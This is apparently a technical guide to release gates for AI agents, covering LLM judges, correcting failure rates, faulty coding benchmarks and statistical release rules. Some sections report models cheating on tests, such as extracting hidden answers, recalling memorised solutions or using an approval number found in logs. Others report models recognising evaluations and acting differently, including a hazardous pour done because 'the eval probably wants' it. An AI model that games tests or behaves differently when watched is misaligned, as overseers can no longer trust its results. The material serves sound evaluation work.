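
Raw agreement can make a poor judge look good when most marks are the same. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a judge with a rule that checks whether the trace supports the agent's answer. They agree on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, and two graders handing out marks at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

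κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is 0.09, while *SkillForgeBench* and *iPrefBench* both report values of about 0.9.

Verma and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 321,648 evaluations. Six judges marked the tool calls that five models had proposed for 3,808 business tasks, each in an easy, a medium and a hard wording, and the researchers compared these marks with their scorer's. For hard wordings with no reference answer, the paper reports scores of 77–82% for all six judges, on a scale where unrelated marks would get 50%. Its full results range from 69% to 85% and depend far more on which model made the calls than on which judge marked them, so using a larger judge helped little. A panel of all six did no better than the best single judge.

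Asking one judge to reason step by step changed its alignment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Having a judge score each criterion separately raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points in one pairing of judge and agent. In a second pairing the gain was smaller, and alignment fell slightly on hard cases. A reference answer helped some judges and hurt others. It lowered the alignment of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points, which the researchers attribute to anchoring, where the judge marks down a valid sequence because it differs from the reference. When they gave Gemini the reference for a different task, its alignment on medium and hard cases stayed the same, which suggests that having any reference lowered alignment, whatever it contained.

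Studies of text grading have found that judges also favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own model. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds that judges grading traces can fail to notice when an agent calls a tool that does not exist or passes wrong arguments. Missing a wrong argument would matter a great deal to the shop, since a refund of $420 instead of $240 differs from a correct one only in an argument.

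Agreement figures are also a poor guide to how many real faults a judge catches. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic gate failed none of 100 generated test conversations, while human review found 23 distinct defects in them. Typical faults in the study were orders that the agent placed without a clear confirmation and items that it added to the cart unasked, which a grader has to compare several turns to find.

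The judge's notes mention many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it recorded a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the confirmation step or the cart. But the rubric had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores did not affect the gate anyway, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed assertion. The zero therefore reflects how the company set up the judge more than what the judge could detect. Zhang and colleagues propose adding headings for state, safety and recovery, showing the judge the cart before and after each turn, and letting a bad mark fail the run. They have not yet tested how much these changes would help.

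### Human reviewers and labelled runs

People can follow a long conversation and recognise a defect that the rubric doesn't mention, but they are slow and also miss things. Two reviewers independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight conversations on which they disagreed, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Human labels are still the best available standard for most judges, but a team that relies on one reviewer will undercount defects.

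Labels are most useful when the labeller has not seen the judge's verdict. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts each marked the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They worked from the same instructions, success criteria and database changes as the judge. If they had seen more, their disagreements with the judge might have come from its missing information rather than its bad judgement.

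A random sample may contain too few failures to test a judge. An agent that fails 5% of the time will produce about five failures in 100 runs, and a judge that catches four of them could have a true detection rate of 50% or 95%. *BabelJudge* avoids this problem by planting faults in good traces, for example by swapping a tool's name, removing a required argument or altering a tool's result. The correct grade is then known without any labelling. But planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the shop should add real violations from its own records.

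### Correcting the failure rate

Two rates describe how a grader errs. The detection rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. The observed failure rate is a mixture of both:

observed = true × detection rate + (1 − true) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true failure rate gives

true failure rate = (observed failure rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

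Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses it in this form for failure rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalent for pass rates.

Suppose the shop's grader is an LLM judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. It flagged 24 of 200 runs, or 12%, so the true failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. In whole runs, the estimate looks like this:

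| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Clean runs | 9 | 172 | 181 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

About 62% of the 24 flagged runs are real failures, but the formula can't identify which ones, so somebody has to read them all. The formula also suggests that about four of the 176 passing runs, which nobody would normally read, are real failures.

The corrected pass rate is 90.7%, still below the required 95%, so on this estimate correcting for grading errors alone would not lift the block. However, the limit of ten failures does not suit this judge. A flawless candidate would receive ten false flags on average and would exceed the limit by chance about 40% of the time.

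Lee and colleagues show that a judge of this kind scores good agents too low and bad agents too high. With the shop's judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true pass rate of 80%, and above that the raw score is too low.

The detection and false alarm rates are estimates, so the team must include their uncertainty in the result. Suppose the shop measured them on 50 violations and 100 clean runs. The formula from Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from just under 1% to about 18% for the true failure rate, which includes the 5% the shop allows. The false alarm rate adds much more to this uncertainty than the detection rate does, because most runs are clean. Labelling 300 more clean runs would narrow the range to roughly 3% to 17%, but the shop would need more test runs to narrow it much further.

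Resampling is another way to do this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier caught 61 of 70 positive cases and correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative ones. The analysis redraws both rates at random 10,000 times, applies the correction each time and reports the middle 95% of the results.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small, as it is for weak judges. For example, if a judge flags 30% of real failures and 20% of clean runs, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten. The correction is also useless for a grader that never flags anything, because no formula can recover the number of failures from its results. The coffee brand's gate, for example, reported no failures in a batch with 23 defects.

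Reusing the two error rates for a different agent assumes that the judge errs equally often on both agents. That is doubtful for the refund agent, because the candidate runs on a new model and may phrase its replies differently, so the labelled set should contain runs from both the candidate and the baseline.

### When the judge or the rubric changes

Changing the judge or rubric changes the detection and false alarm rates, so an old threshold no longer represents the same standard. With the current judge, a candidate that fails exactly 5% of cases would get 17 or 18 flags in 200 runs. With a better judge, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, it would get about 13. A team that set its limit at 17 for the current judge and kept it for the better one would accept candidates with a true failure rate of just over 7%.

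Resetting thresholds after such a change is called re-baselining. *Eval Gate Operations*, the operating guide of the shopping-rewards company Fetch Rewards, requires anyone making a major rubric change to tick a box confirming that they have re-baselined the thresholds or filed a follow-up task to do so. Wording changes go through ordinary review. The company chose a checkbox over a script because a script that compares two texts would flag harmless edits and could miss a short edit that changes every score.

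The checkbox prompts the author to think about the problem at the right moment, but the follow-up option allows a new rubric to go live with old thresholds. Grading the baseline's stored traces with both rubrics before the change is safer and immediately shows how far the marks have moved.

### Faulty tests

A grader can apply its criteria perfectly and still give the wrong mark if the criteria are wrong. In 2026, OpenAI found this problem in two well-known coding benchmarks. In both, a model must reproduce a real change to a software project from a written description, and hidden tests grade the result.

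SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that software engineers had already screened for faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. That share applies only to the problems o3 struggled with, but the faulty ones, about 82, make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

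Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In one case, the original change had fixed three bugs and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

OpenAI also found that models from three developers, including its own, could reproduce problem descriptions or solutions from memory, so a pass may show that the answer was in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while reasoning about one of them it recalled a parameter from the project's release notes.

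OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automatic filter to select 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor who reviewed the full set estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

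In those tasks, the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. Teams tend to investigate failures rather than passes, so they will discover this kind of fault last. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

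All these faults could occur in the shop's 200 scenarios. A narrow test might fail any reply that lacks one exact sentence. A wide test might require the agent to offer a return label that the policy doesn't mention, and a test with low coverage might check the amount of a refund but not which order it was for. Scenarios that every version of the agent has failed, or that every version has passed, are worth rechecking.

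### How to score a run that cheats

An agent can also reach the right result by exploiting the test. The team then has to decide whether to count the run as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out.

This choice can change a result completely. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

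| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, and nobody observed whether it could. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have given different results.

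The effect can also decide whether a release passes its gate. Suppose the gate requires a 95% pass rate, and an agent passes 85 of 100 runs honestly, fails five, and passes ten by using an approval number it found in the test system's logs. Its pass rate is 85% if the team counts those ten runs as failures, 94.4% if the team leaves them out, and 95% if the team counts them as successes, so the agent meets the requirement only in the last case.

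For a refund agent, it is sensible to count runs as failures when the agent uses whatever number it finds, because the shop is testing whether it obtains approval. The report should still give the number of such runs separately, since the test may need repair. The team should also write the rule down before it sees the results, or it will be strongly tempted to choose the most convenient figure. It must also distinguish cheating from finding a loophole in the policy itself, as Opus 4.5 did in the flight-booking task without breaking any rule.

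### Agents that recognise a test

A passing result is evidence about live use only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings, and models can often tell them apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, then scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated a test. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models had given the test the higher score between 76% and 89% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same developer's older ones.

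These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that it considers the question unprompted during its work. Its written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it suspects a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous robot tasks, the reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn runs and 6% of runs where the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

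That model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. The gap may come from the tasks, since an obviously dangerous request looks more like a test and is easier to refuse. Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. In one run, a model reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and carried out the hazardous pour.

Experiments that manipulate a model's awareness of being tested have found different effects. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little change in their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents describing how evaluations work, and the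 models then scored as safer without mentioning a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

A team therefore cannot assume a fixed discount for a model's awareness that it is being tested, and correcting for grading errors doesn't help. Even if the judge marked every run correctly, the runs may misrepresent how the agent behaves with customers. This doubt is greatest for tests of whether a model is safe or honest. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that a model may present itself as more trustworthy if it infers that its release depends on appearing safe. Failures can also mislead, because a model may break a rule when it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

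*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had early access to Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, and gave the model's strong awareness of being evaluated as a reason.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in the standard version of the tool. The shop could remove obvious signs from its own scenarios, such as customers called "Test User" or orders numbered 0001, and base more of them on real conversations. It could then compare how often the agent pays without approval in the test and in the first weeks of a staged rollout. A higher rate in live use could mean that the agent had recognised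 the test, or that real customers had asked for things no scenario covered. Either way, the test would have overstated the agent's reliability.

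## From scores to a decision to release, hold or block

The refund agent passed 176 of its 200 scenarios, or 88%, but the shop requires 95%. Another 200 scenarios of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Before blocking the release, the team needs to know how far 88% could be from the agent's true pass rate, and that depends mainly on the number of runs.

### Confidence intervals

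A 95% confidence interval is a range around the observed pass rate. If a team repeated the whole test many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true pass rate. Bhardwaj calculates the range with a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For n runs with an observed pass rate p̂, the two limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

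where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

A simpler formula, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), appears in many textbooks but is unreliable near 100%. If an agent passes 50 of 50 runs, the simpler formula gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent's true pass rate is certain to be 100%. Wilson's formula gives a range of 92.9% to 100%.

### The three-way rule

Under Bhardwaj's rule, the gate releases the candidate if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, blocks it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise holds it. In his example, the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs.

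| Passes | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Hold |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Hold |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Release |

The limits in the table come from the formula, and Bhardwaj's differ by up to 0.3 percentage points. The score is the same in each row, but only the row with 200 runs has enough to rule out a true rate below 85%. With 179 passes in that row instead of 180, the interval would start at 84.5% and the gate would hold the candidate.

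The shop's grader passed the refund agent on 176 of 200 runs, which gives an interval of 82.8% to 91.8% for the pass rate. The whole interval is below 95%, so the gate blocks the candidate. This calculation assumes that the grader marked every run correctly. Including uncertainty about the grader widens the range to roughly 82% to 99%, which includes 95%, so the same rule would return a hold.

The three-way rule is also much stricter about releases than the shop's original limit of ten failures. With 200 runs and a threshold of 95%, it releases a candidate with at most three failures, holds one with four to 16, and blocks one with 17 or more. An agent that truly passes 98% of cases would have only a 43% chance of release. With 1,000 runs, the same agent would almost always be released. Those runs cost $30 at three cents each but $5,000 at $5 each, so a team with an expensive agent may have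 to accept more holds or a lower confidence level.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty scenarios run ten times each don't count as 200 independent runs, because an agent that fails a scenario once will probably fail it again. If all ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the team would have only 20 independent results.

The overall pass rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. It points out that test sets often contain extra critical cases on purpose, so the overall pass rate reflects the design of the test and not the traffic. Suppose the shop's agent passes 98 of 100 ordinary scenarios and 78 of 100 with large refunds, which is 88% overall. If large refunds make up only a tenth of real requests, the expected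 pass rate in live use is 96%, which is above the threshold. The team should decide which figure counts before it sees the results, and it may want a separate threshold for large refunds in any case.

### Comparison with the baseline

A fixed threshold shows whether the candidate is good enough, but not whether it is worse than the version customers already have. If the baseline passes only 80% of the same scenarios, blocking a candidate that passes 88% leaves customers with the worse agent. A comparison with the baseline can miss a gradual decline. If each of five releases is two points worse than the last, no single comparison is likely to detect the change, but the agent ends up ten points worse. Using both tests is therefore safer.

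To detect a fall of δ in the pass rate, a comparison needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

runs of each version. Here p_b and p_c are the true pass rates of the baseline and the candidate. The value z₁ sets the chance of a false alarm (1.645 for 5%), and z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall (1.282 for 90%). For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives 215 runs of each version. For a fall from 90% to 85% it gives 746, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

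When there are few runs, finding no significant fall in scores is weak evidence that the candidate is no worse. Bhardwaj's gate therefore passes a candidate only if the test had the power to detect a fall large enough to matter. Without that power, the result is inconclusive and the gate holds the candidate.

Bhardwaj's rule returns a fail only if the drop in score is statistically significant and at least as large as δ. The second condition is meant to stop a gate from blocking a release over a tiny, measurable drop, but it undermines the promised 90% power. If δ is ten points and the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop will be smaller about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of such regressions however many runs the team makes. A team that wants to catch ten-point drops should set the minimum observed drop lower, for instance at five points.

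Zeloni and colleagues simulated what happens when a team has fewer cases than the formula requires. For both the candidate and the baseline, their gate starts by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the results. It then draws many pairs of plausible pass rates and calculates the share in which the candidate is more than three percentage points worse than the baseline. In its stricter setting, the gate sends the candidate to a person if this share reaches 40% and blocks it at 80%.

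In the simulation, the baseline passed 80% to 90% of cases, depending on their type. The candidate was five points worse, equally good or five points better. For comparison, a simple rule released any candidate that scored no more than three points below the baseline. Each row of the table shows the results of 1,000 simulated tests.

| True change | Cases | Simple rule releases | Probability gate releases | Sends to review | Blocks |
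|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Even with 200 cases, the probability gate released more than a fifth of the worse candidates. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would take more than 900 runs of each version, by the formula above.

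With the review threshold set at 40%, the gate released fewer bad candidates than the simple rule at every sample size, but also fewer good ones. At the default threshold of 50%, it released between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse candidates, which at some sample sizes was no better than the simple rule. Zeloni and colleagues attribute the reduction in bad releases to the lower threshold. A simple rule with a narrower margin, say one point instead of three, might have worked about as well, but they did not test one.

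### Scenarios that flip from pass to fail

When both versions run the same scenarios, the team can compare them one scenario at a time and identify regressions (pass to fail) and fixes (fail to pass). Suppose the refund agent's baseline passed 184 of the 200 scenarios and the candidate passed 176. Those totals would be the same whether the update broke 10 scenarios and fixed 2 or broke 22 and fixed 14.

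Ten bad flips (scenarios that went from pass to fail) out of 12 and 22 out of 36 both give a net loss of eight scenarios, but the first is stronger evidence that the update made the agent worse. If the update made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Ten or more bad flips out of 12 would then happen by chance about 2% of the time, and 22 or more out of 36 about 12% of the time. The list of broken scenarios also gives the programmers a place to start.

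*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) builds a gate around these flips as part of a pipeline that improves an agent automatically, one candidate at a time. In each round, the pipeline runs the current version on a set of development tasks. A language model then describes the symptoms of each failure without seeing the agent's prompt or code, and scripts look for patterns in those descriptions. The pipeline uses the patterns to write a new candidate and runs it on the same tasks. The gate weighs regressions against fixes and checks whether the fixed failures are ones the candidate was supposed to repair.

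On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, the gate accepted eight of 11 candidates. It rejected the third, which fixed 42 tasks and broke 28, although a gate based only on the average score would have accepted it because the average rose. The first candidate had fixed 38 tasks and broken four. The last broke three, fewer than some accepted candidates, but fixed only two. Zhang leaves the exact thresholds to each team, so another team could not reproduce these decisions from the description.

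Zhang then removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed, using WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

| | With flip gate | Without flip gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fixed | 214 | 230 |
| Tasks broken | 18 | 95 |
| Bad releases | 0 | 4 |
| Pass rate on development tasks | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Pass rate on unseen test tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The gate greatly reduced the number of broken tasks. The count of bad releases adds little evidence, because Zhang defines a bad release as one with too many regressions, which is what the gate rejects. The gate did not raise the score on unseen tasks. The small difference in that score is weak evidence for or against the gate, since the paper's main results give 35.5% for the same full pipeline.

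The gap between development tasks and unseen tasks is more worrying. All the flips in the table come from the development tasks, which the pipeline had been using to improve the agent, and the agent passed those more than twice as often as new ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the gate prevents regressions on tasks it has never used. A product team has the same problem if it repeatedly edits its prompt to satisfy the same 200 scenarios. Keeping some scenarios hidden from the developers partly solves this.

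Flips also occur when nothing has changed, as the *WatchPoint* comparison of identical runs showed. Zhang's definitions use one mark per task for each version, so chance flips and real regressions look the same. To measure how many flips occur by chance, a team can run the baseline twice and count the flips between the two runs.

### Harms too rare to measure

Some failures are serious enough that even one in a hundred is too many. If the refund agent makes no unapproved payment in 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be close to 3%. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without a failure. In general, n clean runs rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

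Only runs in which the harm could have happened count towards n. If 40 of the shop's 200 scenarios involve refunds above $100 and the harm occurs in none of them, that result is still consistent with a rate of about 7% among such refunds.

A single failure also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One unapproved payment in 200 runs gives a confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.8%, or between nine and 280 such payments in 10,000 similar requests. But that one failure proves that the agent can make an unapproved payment, and for some harms, one failure is enough reason to block the release.

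When a harm is rare, running more ordinary scenarios is usually a poor use of money. The team will learn more from scenarios that tempt the agent to skip approval, such as an angry customer who claims that a manager has already approved the refund. These are far more likely to expose the fault, although their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in live use. Fixing the refund tool so that it rejects payments without the required approval would remove this harm altogether, and the team would no longer have to estimate how often the model fails to ask for approval.

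### Many checks at once

A gate that runs many checks will sometimes block a good candidate by chance. If a gate has 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Checks on the same runs usually overlap, so the real figure will often be lower, but it can still be high enough for developers to stop taking blocks seriously.

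Bhardwaj corrects for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which uses each check's p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the candidate were no worse than the baseline. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of checks, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose five checks give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.2 and 0.6. The first two are below their limits of 0.01 and 0.0125, so they count as regressions. The third is above its limit of 0.0167, so the method stops there, although 0.020 would have counted as a regression if it had been the only check.

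The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real regressions harder to detect. With 20 checks, the strictest limit is 0.0025. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at that limit, with 90% power, takes 418 runs of each version, compared with 215 at a limit of 0.05.

Holds also become more likely as checks are added, and this correction doesn't prevent that. Bhardwaj's rule for a whole test suite allows a release only if every scenario gets a clear pass. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of a clear pass on each of 20 independent checks, it has only a 12% chance of passing all of them. A team can reduce both problems by choosing in advance a few checks that can hold or block a release, and reporting the others for information only.

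### Why a safety floor needs its own threshold

Averaging several scores lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. Fast replies can then offset disclosures of customer data, even though they don't help the customers affected. If a candidate scores 98% on task success, 97% on tone, 99% on speed and 70% on safety, its average is 91%. A gate that requires an average of 90% would release it, although it failed 30% of the safety tests.

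A safety floor is a minimum that other scores cannot offset. Zeloni and colleagues build one into their gate as a fixed list of critical failures, including disclosing personal data or passwords, using forbidden phrases and citing the wrong version of a document. One such failure on a single test case blocks the release, even if someone has configured that check only to report its results, so a mistake in the settings cannot switch off the floor.

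Blocking on a single failure works best for checks that rarely make mistakes. If a check wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, a flawless candidate has an 87% chance of at least one flag in 200 runs. The shop can safely let a coded rule block the release when it finds a payment without approval. If an LLM judge flags a trace as possibly misleading a customer, a person should read the trace before the release is blocked.

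Missing results can also hide a safety problem. Suppose a judge crashes on 30 of 200 runs and the team calculates the pass rate from the other 170. If the crashes happened on the longest conversations, the team has left out the runs most likely to contain problems. Zeloni and colleagues give such cases a separate outcome, "not evaluable". In their gate, a release with some missing results goes to a person, and a release cannot pass just because evidence is missing.

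The same gate does not repair a judge's malformed output. If the judge returns a score well outside the range from 0 to 1, the gate records an error and requests a manual review, because changing the score to 0 or 1 would make the error look like a terrible or perfect result.

### Stopping a test early

A team that fixes the number of runs in advance may keep testing after the outcome is clear. Sequential testing avoids this by checking the evidence after every run, but it needs limits designed for repeated checks. A team that instead recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every run, and stops as soon as the answer looks clear, will make more errors than the 95% level implies.

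Bhardwaj adapts a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares two possibilities, for example that the agent's true pass rate is 90% and that it is 80%, by keeping a running total. Each pass adds log(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure adds log(0.2/0.1), or +0.693, so one failure cancels about six passes. With a 5% chance of rejecting a good agent and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one, the test accepts the agent when the total reaches log(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and rejects it when the total reaches log(0.90/0.05), or +2.89. Twenty passes in a row would be enough to accept the agent, and five failures in a row would be enough to reject it.

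The average length of the test is the expected final total divided by the average step. For an agent that passes 90% of its runs, the expected final total is 0.95 × (−2.25) + 0.05 × 2.89 = −1.99. The average step is 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693 = −0.037, so the test takes about 54 runs. The same calculation for an agent that passes 80% also gives about 54.

Bhardwaj works through this example too, but his figures do not follow from his own formulas.

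| | Runs in Bhardwaj's example | Runs from his formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 109 | 190 |
| Sequential test, true pass rate 90% | 52 | 54 |
| Sequential test, true pass rate 80% | 34 | 54 |

(His printed formula for the 90% case has a sign error and gives −54.) The error matters most for the bad agent, because he says in the example that the test will expose it after 34 runs on average. His cost estimate uses about 100 runs per scenario, which follows from his fixed-sample formula only for an agent that passes about 95% of its runs.

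The sequential test saves about half the runs, using 54 instead of the roughly 102 given by the usual formula for testing one version against a fixed standard. The corrected figures overstate the saving at 72%, from 190 runs to 54, because their fixed-sample formula includes a factor of two meant for comparing two versions.

The saving also depends on the agent's pass rate. An agent that passes 95% of its runs would finish this test after about 29 runs on average, while one that passes 85%, halfway between the two possibilities, would need about 80. Some tests would go on much longer, so teams set a maximum number of runs and hold the candidate if the test reaches it without a result.

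Bhardwaj recommends a maximum of 30 runs per scenario for routine checks and considers this enough to detect falls of 15 points or more. But the comparison formula calls for 106 runs of each version to detect a fall from 90% to 75%. With 30 runs of each, the chance of detecting that fall is just under half.

His 7,605 trials used agents for online shopping, customer support and writing code. He reports that sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78% for all three. His worked example would give a smaller saving, but the difference is possible if the agents were far from the dividing line or if the fixed number used for comparison was high. The result shows that the method can save many trials, but it comes from the framework's own author and does not show how often such a gate makes the right decision about a real release.

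For the refund agent, a sequential test of a 95% pass rate against a 90% pass rate would have led to a block after about 80 runs on average, if the true rate is 88%. The shop would have to run its scenarios in random order, because a test that begins with the hardest ones could stop before it reaches the rest. Stopping early would also leave the team with about ten failures to study instead of 24, and less chance of seeing a rare harm.

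### From test results to a release rule

Bhardwaj combines these parts in a rule with three outcomes: deploy, block or manual review. The gate blocks if any scenario fails. It deploys if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour. All other cases go to manual review. He argues that an inconclusive result should not block automatically, because a team may reasonably accept one after looking at the evidence.

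The coverage requirement is there because a pass rate describes only what the scenarios tested. Bhardwaj measures coverage in five ways: the share of tools the agent used in the tests, the share of possible paths it followed, the variety of states it reached, the extreme inputs it tried on its tools, and the share of intended models the team tested. He combines them in a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. A low value reduces this mean more than it would an ordinary average, but not always enough. If the tests used three of ten tools and scored perfectly on the other four measures, overall coverage would be 0.79. With a minimum of 0.75, the gate could deploy an agent with seven untested tools. A separate minimum for each measure would prevent this, for the same reason that safety needs its own minimum.

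A build system can also turn holds into blocks. Bhardwaj's software returns 0 for deploy, 1 for block and 2 for manual review, but most build systems treat any number other than 0 as a failure. Unless the team configures 2 as a warning, such a system will stop every held candidate as if the gate had blocked it.

### One gate over 38 evaluations

The best-documented gate decisions come from Maiorano's case, the marketing-analytics assistant whose gate let 36 builds through and rejected two. The gate compared five scores with fixed thresholds, without using confidence intervals. Any score below 70% of its threshold triggered a "rollback", and a smaller miss led to a hold.

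| Measure | Required | Rollback below | Range over 38 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | at least 80% | 56% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept from turn to turn | at least 90% | 63% | 100% every time |
| Response time (19 of 20 answers within) | under 15 seconds | no clear line | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety | at least 95% | 66.5% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers with sources, where needed | at least 80% | 56% | 50% to 100% |

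Maiorano set the thresholds from earlier internal use. Task success had been about 92% to 95% before the study, so a threshold of 80% left a margin of at least 12 points. This margin avoids false blocks while the test bank grows, but it also lets a build lose ten points of task success and still go forward.

The rollback line has no clear meaning for response time, where lower is better. The published pseudocode applies the same rule to every measure. As written, it would reject any build that answered in under 10.5 seconds and accept one that took a minute. The real gate cannot have worked this way, because it promoted several builds that took eight or nine seconds, but a gate copied from the pseudocode would have this error.

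Maiorano recalculated the 38 decisions with some measures removed to find out which ones mattered. The gate would have promoted all 38 builds without the check on sources, but removing the safety check would have changed nothing. This is because, as the ranges in the table show, four of the five measures never missed their thresholds, so the record tests only the check on sources. The two rollbacks were consecutive, had the same score for sources, and may well reflect a single fault. The gate then promoted the remaining 36 builds.

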